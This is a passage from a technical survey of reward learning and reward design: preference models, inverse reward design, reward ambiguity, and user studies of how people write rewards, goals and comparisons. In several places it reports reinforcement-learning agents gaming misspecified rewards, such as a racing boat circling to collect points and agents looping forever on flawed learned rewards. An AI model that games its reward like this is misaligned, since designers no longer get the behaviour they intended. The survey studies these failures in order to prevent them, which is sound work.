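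If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that systems built on partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Such a system learns the optimal advantage, which is how much each action loses compared with the best available action, rather than the reward. For the robot above, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

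An agent trained on these numbers as if they were rewards still heads for the goal. It also learns more easily, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. But estimation errors can make the learned numbers around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, and an agent with no time limit can then gain more by circling forever than by finishing. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking these numbers for rewards often does little harm, but that directly picking the action with the highest learned number would be simpler.

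Another option is to influence people so that their answers fit the preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores this approach.

### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward is also choosing from a set of options, namely all the rewards they could have written. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer favours rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations used for training:

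P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent infers which true rewards could have led a sensible designer to write the reward it was given.

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot gives −1 for each square of dirt, −2 for each square of grass, and nothing for lava, because the training map has none. The true value of a lava square could be −10, 0 or +10. All three values lead to the same true return on the training map, so the written reward is equally likely under each. The agent therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, although it does learn something about grass.

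When the robot encounters lava, it can take a short route across four squares of dirt and two of lava, or a detour across ten squares of dirt. A robot that takes the written reward literally gets −4 for the short route and −10 for the detour, so it drives through the lava. Averaging over the three candidates wouldn't help, because the average value of lava is still 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with cautious planning, in which the robot chooses the route with the best worst case. The short route's reward could be as low as −24, so the robot takes the detour.

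They tested the idea in a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. With clear labels for each kind of ground, the cautious agents reliably avoided the lava. They also did better than literal agents when the robot had only raw sensor readings and the designer had never thought of lava. Both kinds of agent did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known types. For the literal agents, this was because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious agents had a harder inference to make, because the written reward now applied to the classifier's output, which isn't a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

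A further test used two sensors that always agreed during training, so the written reward could have relied on either one. On the test map, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The cautious agents headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target. This protects against a form of reward hacking in which two things that occurred together in training no longer do so later.

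A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that designers' errors are random, not systematic. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, no longer requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features, but still requires this of the written reward.

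In the 2017 tests, the researchers chose the written rewards themselves, sometimes at random, and no human designers took part. The tests show that the inference works if designers behave as assumed. Finding out whether designers actually write rewards for familiar cases requires watching them work.

### Different rewards, same answers

Many rewards can fit the same answers, and the unknown value of lava is one example. More data often doesn't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what would remain uncertain even if people gave unlimited answers that followed the assumed formula perfectly.

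#### A constant that reverses the task

The robot in the earlier example gets a reward of −1 for each step. If we add 2 to every reward, it gets 1 for each step instead. The partial return of every three-step clip rises by 6, so the differences between clips stay the same, and so do the Bradley–Terry probabilities. But the best policy is now to stay away from the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2022, and in their experiments it badly hurt the performance of agents trained with the partial-return model.

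Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if every run lasts equally long, because every policy then gains the same amount. Comparisons between clips of different lengths would reveal the constant. For example, changing the reward per step from −1 to 1 changes the returns of a three-step clip and a five-step clip from −3 and −5 to 3 and 5, which reverses their order. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons among all possible clips, including very short ones, would determine the reward of every possible step if people's errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a known β. The result doesn't apply to a study that only shows clips of equal length.

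#### Potential-based shaping

Some changes to a reward never affect which behaviour is best. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this change, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies the same.

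For the robot in the corridor, let γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A step towards the goal now earns −1 + 1 = 0, and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2. Along a complete route, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the first and last values remain. Every complete route from the starting square therefore gains exactly 5, and the order of the routes doesn't change. The direct route's total reward rises from −5 to 0, and the total for a seven-step route with one step back rises from −7 to −2.

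These shaped rewards, 0 and −2, equal the optimal advantages from the earlier example. This is why treating the advantages as rewards did no harm when the system had learned them correctly.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward, other than potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environments. The reward that kept the racing boat circling is an example. The boat gained reward by circling, whereas potential-based shaping without discounting adds nothing for a loop back to the same state.

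This ambiguity is therefore acceptable if the aim is to train an agent, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to interpret the learned rewards. Two people whose learned rewards look quite different may want the same behaviour, and the researcher can't conclude from the values for a single step that one person dislikes that step more than the other does.

#### Why mistakes can be informative

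People who never make mistakes can reveal less than people who sometimes do. Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5, so the agent should refuse. A person who compares outcomes without error will rank winning above safety and safety above losing with either prize, so their answers can't show whether the agent should gamble.

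Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes as the gap between two options grows, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the rate of mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that this is why noisy comparisons can, in principle, contain more information than perfect ones. In practice, extracting that information can require an impractical amount of data. At β = 1, people would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. If people judged by regret, a few answers would be enough to distinguish the two prizes, because they would be judging the decision to gamble rather than its outcome.

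#### New situations

Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback leave only harmless ambiguity if the agent stays in the environment where people gave the feedback. The main exception is error-free comparisons, for the reason just given. If the environment changes, ambiguity that was harmless can become harmful.

Suppose a robot crossing a slippery floor ends up on the left tile half the time and on the right tile half the time. The true reward is 1 for the left tile and −1 for the right. A reward with these values swapped has the same average, 0, so it leads to the same demonstrations, and no number of demonstrations on this floor can show which reward is right. The difference matters when the robot moves to a floor where it slides left 90% of the time, because the average reward for crossing is then 0.8 under the true reward and −0.8 under the swapped one.

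Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this. Wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, a reward that fits the old demonstrations can take any average value. This particular ambiguity arises only when the reward can depend on where an action leads, and not just on the state and the action. The theorem is about which rewards the data permits, so a learning method with a sensible bias towards simple rewards may do better.

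One remedy is to collect feedback in several environments. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that different environments rule out different rewards. Their program first selects informative environments and then the most useful questions within each. Agents taught this way did better in unseen environments than agents taught with evenly spread questions and the same budget.

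They also measured how much each kind of feedback narrowed down the possible rewards. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them most, since each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons were best, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let software choose what to ask for: demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Both results describe how much information answers contain if people follow the model. They don't account for how tiring or difficult each kind of answer is to give.

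### When the model of the person is wrong

The formula with β assumes that people's mistakes are random, but real mistakes are often systematic. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a person who could see only a few steps ahead in a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person noticed the bottom reward and went there. Software that assumed the person could see far ahead and made only random errors concluded that the bottom reward was nearly as good as the top one, or better.

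When the software knew which bias a simulated person had, it could correct for it, and some biases made the reward easier to infer. Using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than any difference between the biases. Software can't easily discover the bias by itself, though. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite work by Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

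No model of people will ever be perfect, and Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, they can take almost any model and any set of demonstrations and construct a person who behaves nearly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is very far from the one the software infers. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

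For better-behaved cases, they prove a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the reward is the distance between its true and inferred parameters. The error in the model is how far its predicted action probabilities are from the real ones in the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from an assumption about how choices respond to rewards. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this assumption fails.

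The researchers then tested the relationship with simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control, and with demonstrations from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed their model from an ideal player to one that imitated these people, the inferred reward steadily improved, with no sudden failures.

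This doesn't contradict the finding about short-sighted people, since treating a very short-sighted person as far-sighted is a large error in the model. But the reassuring evidence is narrow. In Lunar Lander the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed throughout that enough data would identify the reward uniquely. They measured the error in the reward, not in the agent's behaviour. They acknowledge that in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large loss, so they could give no general guarantee of an agent's performance in a new environment.

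## Studies of people writing reward functions and goals

Booth and colleagues watched 30 practitioners write reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoc from four US research universities. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth qualified as an expert, so the participants' experience varied.

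Each session lasted an hour, and participants thought aloud as they worked. They chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. After training at least three agents, they submitted their best combination. The ten participants whose agents spent the most steps without hunger would get a $10 bonus on top of the $40 fee.

The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

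[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

In this notation, the intended objective is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward without shaping, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards.

The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward was supposed to work in all 12 layouts. The first 12 participants had a 6×6 grid, where the walk between food and water took up to 16 steps. They struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid, where the walk took three steps in the easiest layouts and nine in the hardest.

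To judge a participant's reward, the researchers computed the best policy for that reward and the participant's discount factor. They ran this policy and the best policy for the reward [0, 0, 1, 1] for 100 episodes each. The participant's reward was valid for that layout if the two agents spent the same amount of time without hunger.

| Grid | Valid with food and water at adjacent corners | Valid at opposite corners |
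|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4×4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Sixteen of the 30 rewards failed to specify the task, even though participants had only four numbers to set. Inverse reward design would predict the drop from 83% to 47%, since many rewards were right in only some layouts. A participant who trained only a few agents may never have seen a layout where their reward failed.

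The test evaluates the reward and the discount factor together, so a participant with a sound reward could still fail by choosing a discount factor too low for a nine-step walk.

### How a sensible ranking keeps the agent at the water

Participant P25 submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] and explained the numbers by ranking the four states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. Of the two states in between, P25 thought it better not to be thirsty than not to be hungry. The agent, however, maximises the sum of its rewards and can stay in a mediocre state indefinitely, which this seemingly reasonable ranking doesn't take into account.

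If the agent stands at the water and keeps drinking, it is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 on every step. The alternative is to walk to the food, eat until thirst returns and walk back to drink. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent is lucky enough to arrive before it gets thirsty. On average, the round trip then looks like this:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
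| Walk to the food, hungry only | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

That is 0.09 per step, less than a third of what the agent earns by staying put. Most trips earn less than this, because the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on every step and so reaches the food in time on only 0.9⁹ = 39% of its attempts. On the others it has to turn back without eating, losing 1 per step. Counting those attempts, the eat-and-drink cycle earns about −0.08 per step. Under P25's reward, the best policy is to drink forever, which leaves the agent hungry throughout.

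The same arithmetic shows why the layout matters. The next table gives the undiscounted average reward per step for P25's reward, the intended objective and [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which another participant, P23, submitted.

| Reward | Staying at the water | Cycle, food 3 steps away | Cycle, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Intended | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

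When the food is nearby, the cycle scores highest under all three rewards, though only narrowly under P25's. When the food is far away, it scores highest only under the intended reward. Booth and colleagues' own test likewise found P23's reward valid at adjacent corners and invalid at opposite ones.

Removing the reward for standing at the water would not have fixed P25's reward function. With [−1, 0, −0.35, 1], staying earns 0 per step and the nine-step cycle earns −0.20, because the penalty for being hungry and thirsty makes leaving the water too risky. P5 noticed this kind of problem during the session, remarking that the agent would expect to be penalised on its way back to the water.

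### What the participants said they were doing

Booth and colleagues analysed the transcripts by summarising each statement and grouping the summaries into themes. They found that 83% of participants set their numbers as P25 did, by asking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit a state.

People can evidently know how a reward might go wrong and still find the arithmetic hard to do in their heads. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water and collect that reward, but P23's submitted reward function gives 0.5 for that state.

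Booth and colleagues consider this short-sighted approach the main cause of the invalid rewards. The worked example shows how it can cause them, but how often it did so is less certain. Since 83% of participants weighed the states this way and 53% wrote invalid rewards, many who took this approach must still have written a valid reward.

These systematic errors are a problem for inverse reward design, which treats designers' errors as random. Software built on that assumption might mistakenly infer that P25 values being hungry beside the water. Booth and colleagues suggest accounting for the systematic errors in the inference.

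Another response is to change how people write rewards. Shi and Knox propose a guided workflow that starts from the outcomes people care about, selects reward terms that measure those outcomes and then uses preference questions to narrow the weights. In Hungry Thirsty, thirst matters only as an obstacle to eating, so a designer who started from outcomes might never have included it in the reward. Other systems use a language model to write the reward, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares several of them.

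### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Participants tried about four different rewards each, and the last one they tried was not always their best. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats another reward with the algorithm and settings used to develop it, but loses to that same reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

The researchers looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They trained new agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. If an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with any of the three algorithms, they counted the final one as overfit. By this test, 15 of the 22 participants had overfitted.

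P20, for example, had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. Agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent 138,092 of a million training steps without hunger when they used the earlier reward, but only 1,031 when they used the submitted one.

Some cases may be less clear. "Clearly beat" meant a difference of at least 20,000 steps, averaged over ten training runs, and such averages can be very noisy. In a related experiment, one reward averaged about 232,000 steps over ten runs with DDQN, but for 30 further runs Booth and colleagues report an interval centred on about 139,000. They had picked that reward for its extreme result, so some drop was likely, but this drop is more than four times the threshold. The test also leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it can't confirm that the submitted reward was better with those.

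Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting computationally, using a much larger set of 5,196 rewards. They ranked the rewards by how well agents did during training, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order, although noise in the averages would also lower this number. They recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to aid training, which can change with the algorithm.

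### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

If even trained people struggle with rewards, it might be better to let them state a goal, which is a list of facts that should be true at the end. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course.

In the main study, 15 participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. After each video, they tried to specify the behaviour it showed, both as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they selected facts such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". For the reward, they filled in a grid with a score for each pairing of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

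Rani and colleagues counted a goal as correct if it contained the right facts, and a reward as correct if the best policy under it reproduced the behaviour in the video. People did not write correct goals more often than correct rewards, though the researchers had expected them to.

| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 8 of 45 (17.8%) | 21 of 45 (46.7%) |
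| Videos also show which facts become false | 5 | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |

#### Why so many goals were wrong

The most common mistake was to describe a step of the task rather than its result, by including a fact that was true only partway through. For example, the robot picks up the suitcase, carries it and puts it down, and the participant lists "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal. A goal describes the end of the task, when the suitcase is on the floor, so the robot can't satisfy every fact in the goal.

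The same habit does little harm in a reward, because a robot that earns points for picking up the suitcase can still earn more by finishing the job. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show facts becoming false, the share of correct goals was much higher. Much of the gap in the main study therefore seems to come from people misunderstanding what a goal is, and a better interface can reduce that misunderstanding.

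#### Are people equally good at both?

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are as capable of specifying rewards as goals, but the evidence is thin. The study with the improved videos had only five participants. The suitcase study had 15 answers of each kind, so a result of 10 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between about 38% and 88%. A large difference between goals and rewards could easily have gone unnoticed.

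Although people were "equally capable" of writing rewards and goals, they often got both wrong. In the main study, more than half of the rewards and more than four-fifths of the goals were wrong, and about a third of the rewards still failed in the follow-ups. The tasks were simple, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness.

The scoring also favoured rewards somewhat. Four of the 21 correct rewards in the main study were underspecified, meaning that other behaviours would have scored just as well as the one in the video. Under the paper's formal definition, even a reward of 0 for everything is correct, because it makes every behaviour equally good. But a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Without the four underspecified rewards, 17 of 45 would be correct (38%), still about twice the figure for goals.

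Rani and colleagues also infer from the suitcase study that scoring actions helped people in the main study, and that scoring facts alone is harder. The results don't clearly support this, since the share of correct rewards was higher without actions (67%) than with them (47%), though the set of tasks also changed.

#### What people found easier

The preference for goals was much clearer. In the main study, participants took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 seconds to specify a reward. They rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and 13 of the 15 found goals easier. They felt that they had performed better with goals, although they had done worse, so choosing an elicitation method based on people's confidence would have led to the less accurate one.

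In the reverse task, another 15 people saw a goal or a reward and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. Scores this high leave little room for a difference to appear, and recognising the right video among three is much easier than writing the reward.

In the main study, 16 of the 21 correct rewards contained more scores than the task required, although Rani and colleagues had expected people to say too little. Extra scores that do no harm in the video's scenario could still change the robot's behaviour in a new one, but they did not test this possibility.

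### Why the two studies need not conflict

By coincidence, 53% of the rewards failed in both Booth and colleagues' study and Rani and colleagues' main study. The tests were too different for this match to show that novices write rewards as well as experts do. Rani and colleagues' participants had to reproduce one behaviour from one starting point, while Booth and colleagues' participants had to write a reward that worked in 12 layouts, where the agent became thirsty at random.

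People in both studies tended to reward intermediate steps, which becomes dangerous when the agent can earn those rewards repeatedly, as the boat did by circling the green blocks. In the suitcase task, the robot couldn't get stuck in a loop, so points for an intermediate step were mostly harmless. In Hungry Thirsty, the agent can collect points for not being thirsty on each of its 200 steps, which is how P25's reward went wrong.

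Booth and colleagues also did not ask anyone to write a goal. Their results show that reward functions are hard to write, and Rani and colleagues' results show that goals can be hard to write too.

It may be possible to combine goals and rewards. Software that plans for a goal takes the shortest route to it, so a list of final facts won't make a robot take a detour, but a reward can. Rani and colleagues show how software can turn a goal into a reward by giving the agent points for each goal fact that is true when it ends the task. People could then state goals, which they prefer, and let the software set the reward values.

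The discount factor also needs care. Suppose one of two goal facts is already true and the other takes ten more steps. Stopping now gives a reward of 1 and finishing gives a discounted reward of 2γ¹⁰, so the agent will finish only if γ is above about 0.93.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

In Booth and colleagues' study, participants could check a reward function only by training an agent, which takes time. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is a quicker check that compares a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a person's.

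*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* illustrates this with a self-driving car. Under the proposed reward, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −50. A car that drives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% gets an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Rank | Person | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe trip | Safe trip (10) |
| 2 | Parked | Risky driving (4) |
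| 3 | Risky driving | Parked (0) |
| 4 | Crash | Crash (−50) |

Four options make six pairs. The two rankings order five pairs the same way and one the opposite way, with no ties, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. To fix the reward, the designer has to set the crash penalty above 90. With a penalty of 100, risky driving is worth −1, the two rankings match and the score is 1. With a penalty of exactly 90, risky driving and parking tie under the reward, and the full formula gives 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

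The one misordered pair matters a great deal because it determines whether a car that can't yet drive safely should set off at all.

The score doesn't change if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping. For shaping, all the trajectories must start from the same state or the same mix of states, because shaping could change the ranking of trajectories with different starts. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* meets this condition by comparing 500 trajectories that share a start state.

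People can't rank hundreds of trajectories, so the coefficient needs to be reliable with only a few. In Hungry Thirsty, the researchers used it to score 54 rewards with small sets of trajectories and again with a set of 1,200. The scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from the full set, and with 25 trajectories the correlation was 0.93. The small sets deliberately mixed poor, middling and good behaviour. If all the trajectories show similar behaviour, the coefficient can miss faults that appear only in other kinds of behaviour.

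### Does the coefficient help designers?

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also includes a study in which 11 practitioners repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Many of these rewards came from Booth and colleagues' participants. The practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and made four choices in each of three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the rewards and their TAC scores, and with the rewards, their scores and a chart comparing the rankings.

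| | Rewards only | With TAC | With TAC and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

When practitioners had just the numbers, they did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not.

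The experiment's design favored the coefficient, though. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure, time without hunger, and the researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The participants' hint was therefore based on the same measure as the correct answers. A real expert would make mistakes and would need time to produce the ranking, and the table leaves out that time. The choices were also fairly clear-cut, since agents trained on the worse reward hardly ate at all in 11 of the 12 pairs.

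Muslimani and colleagues later ran a harder test, again with 11 practitioners, who had to set eight weights from scratch for the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. One of the researchers, serving as the expert, had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. All 11 could see the return their current weights gave each clip, but only six also saw a TAC score.

Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. An average of 20% with a standard error of 20 percentage points implies that one of the five rewards in the group without the score worked almost every time and the other four almost never. If one more of those five people had found a working reward, the gap would have been far smaller. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it comes from very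 few people.

The score didn't save much work either. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it, although they reported a lower workload with the score. For comparison, the game's standard reward led to a successful landing every time.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also tried letting software set the weights. The coefficient only counts agreements, so a learning algorithm can't use it to tell which way to move a weight. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces each count with a smooth function of the difference between the two returns. A badly mispredicted comparison adds at most 2 to this loss. The usual Bradley–Terry loss has no such limit, so a few mistaken answers can change the weights a lot. Agents trained on rewards that Soft-TAC learned from the expert's 148 comparisons landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained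 on rewards from the practitioners who had the score. With the Bradley–Terry loss, agents landed on the pad 50% of the time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Ranking policies instead of trajectories

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue that pairwise comparisons are too coarse. If every comparison pairs a good trajectory with a clearly worse one, an adequate reward and an excellent one can both score 1 by getting them all right. They propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which checks whether the reward correctly orders a series of policies whose quality increases in steps from bad to good.

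The software builds the series from the comparisons. It first trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. From the preferred ones, it estimates how valuable each action would be to an expert. It then improves the poor policy step by step, making valuable actions more likely:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage/α)

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average, measured by the expert's values. α controls the size of each step. If two actions start at 50% each and have advantages of 1 and −1, the better one rises to 88% at α = 1. Wang and colleagues prove that each exact step improves the policy, so the policies' correct order is known without anyone ranking them.

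Finally, the software runs the policies, ranks them by their average return under the proposed reward and compares this ranking with the correct one. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which for n policies is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the correct order of five policies is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but the reward ranks them 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. The worst and best policies are in the right places, so comparing only those two would not reveal the error. Two other policies are each two ranks out of place, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 8/120 = 0.6.

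Wang and colleagues tested both coefficients on rewards of known quality. They took the ground-truth reward for a maze with a key and a door, and added a small or large bonus for reaching an irrelevant square. They similarly added a bonus to the reward for a simulated running cheetah, for keeping its body at a certain height.

| Reward | TAC, maze | PPAC, maze | TAC, cheetah | PPAC, cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
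| Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Ground truth with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

All of these rewards had perfect TAC scores, including those with a large irrelevant bonus, while PPAC distinguished the flawed rewards from the sound ones. This is good evidence that a reward can have serious faults despite a perfect TAC score.

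It is weaker evidence against the TAC formula itself. All the trajectories came from two agents per task, one fully trained and one partly trained, and the maze test used only five from each. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends a varied set of trajectories for this reason. Some of PPAC's advantage may therefore come from the intermediate behaviour it generates, which a person could also have ranked for TAC.

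PPAC also assumes more about its data than TAC does, namely that one policy produced all the preferred trajectories and that this policy is the best possible under the true reward. It needs a simulator or a real environment to run its policies in, whereas TAC needs only recordings. The guarantee that each policy improves on the last no longer holds if there are too few comparisons to estimate the expert's values well. Wang and colleagues also caution that a high score supports a reward only within the range of behaviour that the trajectories cover.

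PPAC assumes that preferred trajectories show expert behaviour. This was close to true in the PPAC experiments, because the preferred trajectories came from fully trained agents. People who compare clips on an elicitation platform often have to choose between two poor attempts, and PPAC would treat the less bad one as expert behaviour.

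## User studies of comparisons and ratings

A person's choice between two clips depends on what they want, but also on which clips they saw, what else was on the screen and how the researchers worded the question. A user study can separate these influences by keeping the task fixed and changing only one of them. If two randomly assigned groups judge the same clips and only the wording differs, any difference in their answers comes from the wording or from chance. Some studies instead have every participant try each version, in varying orders so that practice doesn't favour one version.

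Researchers usually tell participants what the agent should do and count errors against a ground-truth reward that matches those instructions. The results are therefore better evidence of how accurately people can express an assigned goal than of what goals they would choose themselves.

### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kompatscher and colleagues, presents an interface that shows all the recorded behaviour in a ring-shaped chart. The usual interface shows one pair of clips at a time, chosen by the software. The chart groups similar movements together and nests small groups inside larger ones. A person selects two groups, watches the videos, removes any clip that doesn't belong and decides which group comes closer to the desired behaviour.

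A judgement comparing a group of 4 clips with a group of 6 could produce 24 pairwise comparisons for the reward model. The software uses only 6, the size of the larger group, and includes every clip at least once. When the researchers used all possible pairs, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

The software also suggests groups to compare, by adapting disagreement sampling from pairs to groups:

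score = disagreement between groups / (size ratio × disagreement within groups)

The score is high when the reward models disagree about how the two groups compare but agree about the clips inside each group. The score falls as the size ratio, which is the larger group's size divided by the smaller one's, increases.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both interfaces on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further right, and to use height to break ties. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface, in seven rounds, and the software retrained its models after each round.

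| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded in 21 minutes | 100 (reference) | 187 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained agents | 648 | 1,043 |

For every 87 correct and 13 wrong preferences from comparing pairs, comparing groups produced about 167 correct and 20 wrong ones. But the table counts the preferences that the software generated, not the judgements that people made. One careless judgement about two groups can produce several wrong preferences, so 187 preferences from groups probably contain less independent information than 187 separate answers would.

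The group interface led to the better agent for seven of the ten participants and produced the four best agents overall. With so few people, the difference in returns was not statistically significant. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a summary from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, still presents the difference as a 60% improvement, though it notes the small number of participants.

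The paper's headline figure, a 69% increase in returns, comes from a simulation in which a program took the user's place in six tasks. The program found its groups using the clips' true returns, assuming that a person could see the same thing by browsing. Real participants had to judge by eye, and the researchers asked them to follow the software's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

The simulation helps explain where the benefit comes from. When every method used the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the software led to worse agents than ordinary pairs did. Groups chosen by the simulated user still led to better agents than pairs, but the difference was no longer significant. Software-chosen groups therefore seem to help mainly by producing more data, while browsing may also lead to more useful comparisons.

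Participants found the group interface more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. The participant whose agent scored highest called the interface "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round and training users well.

### Choosing the environment as well as the clips

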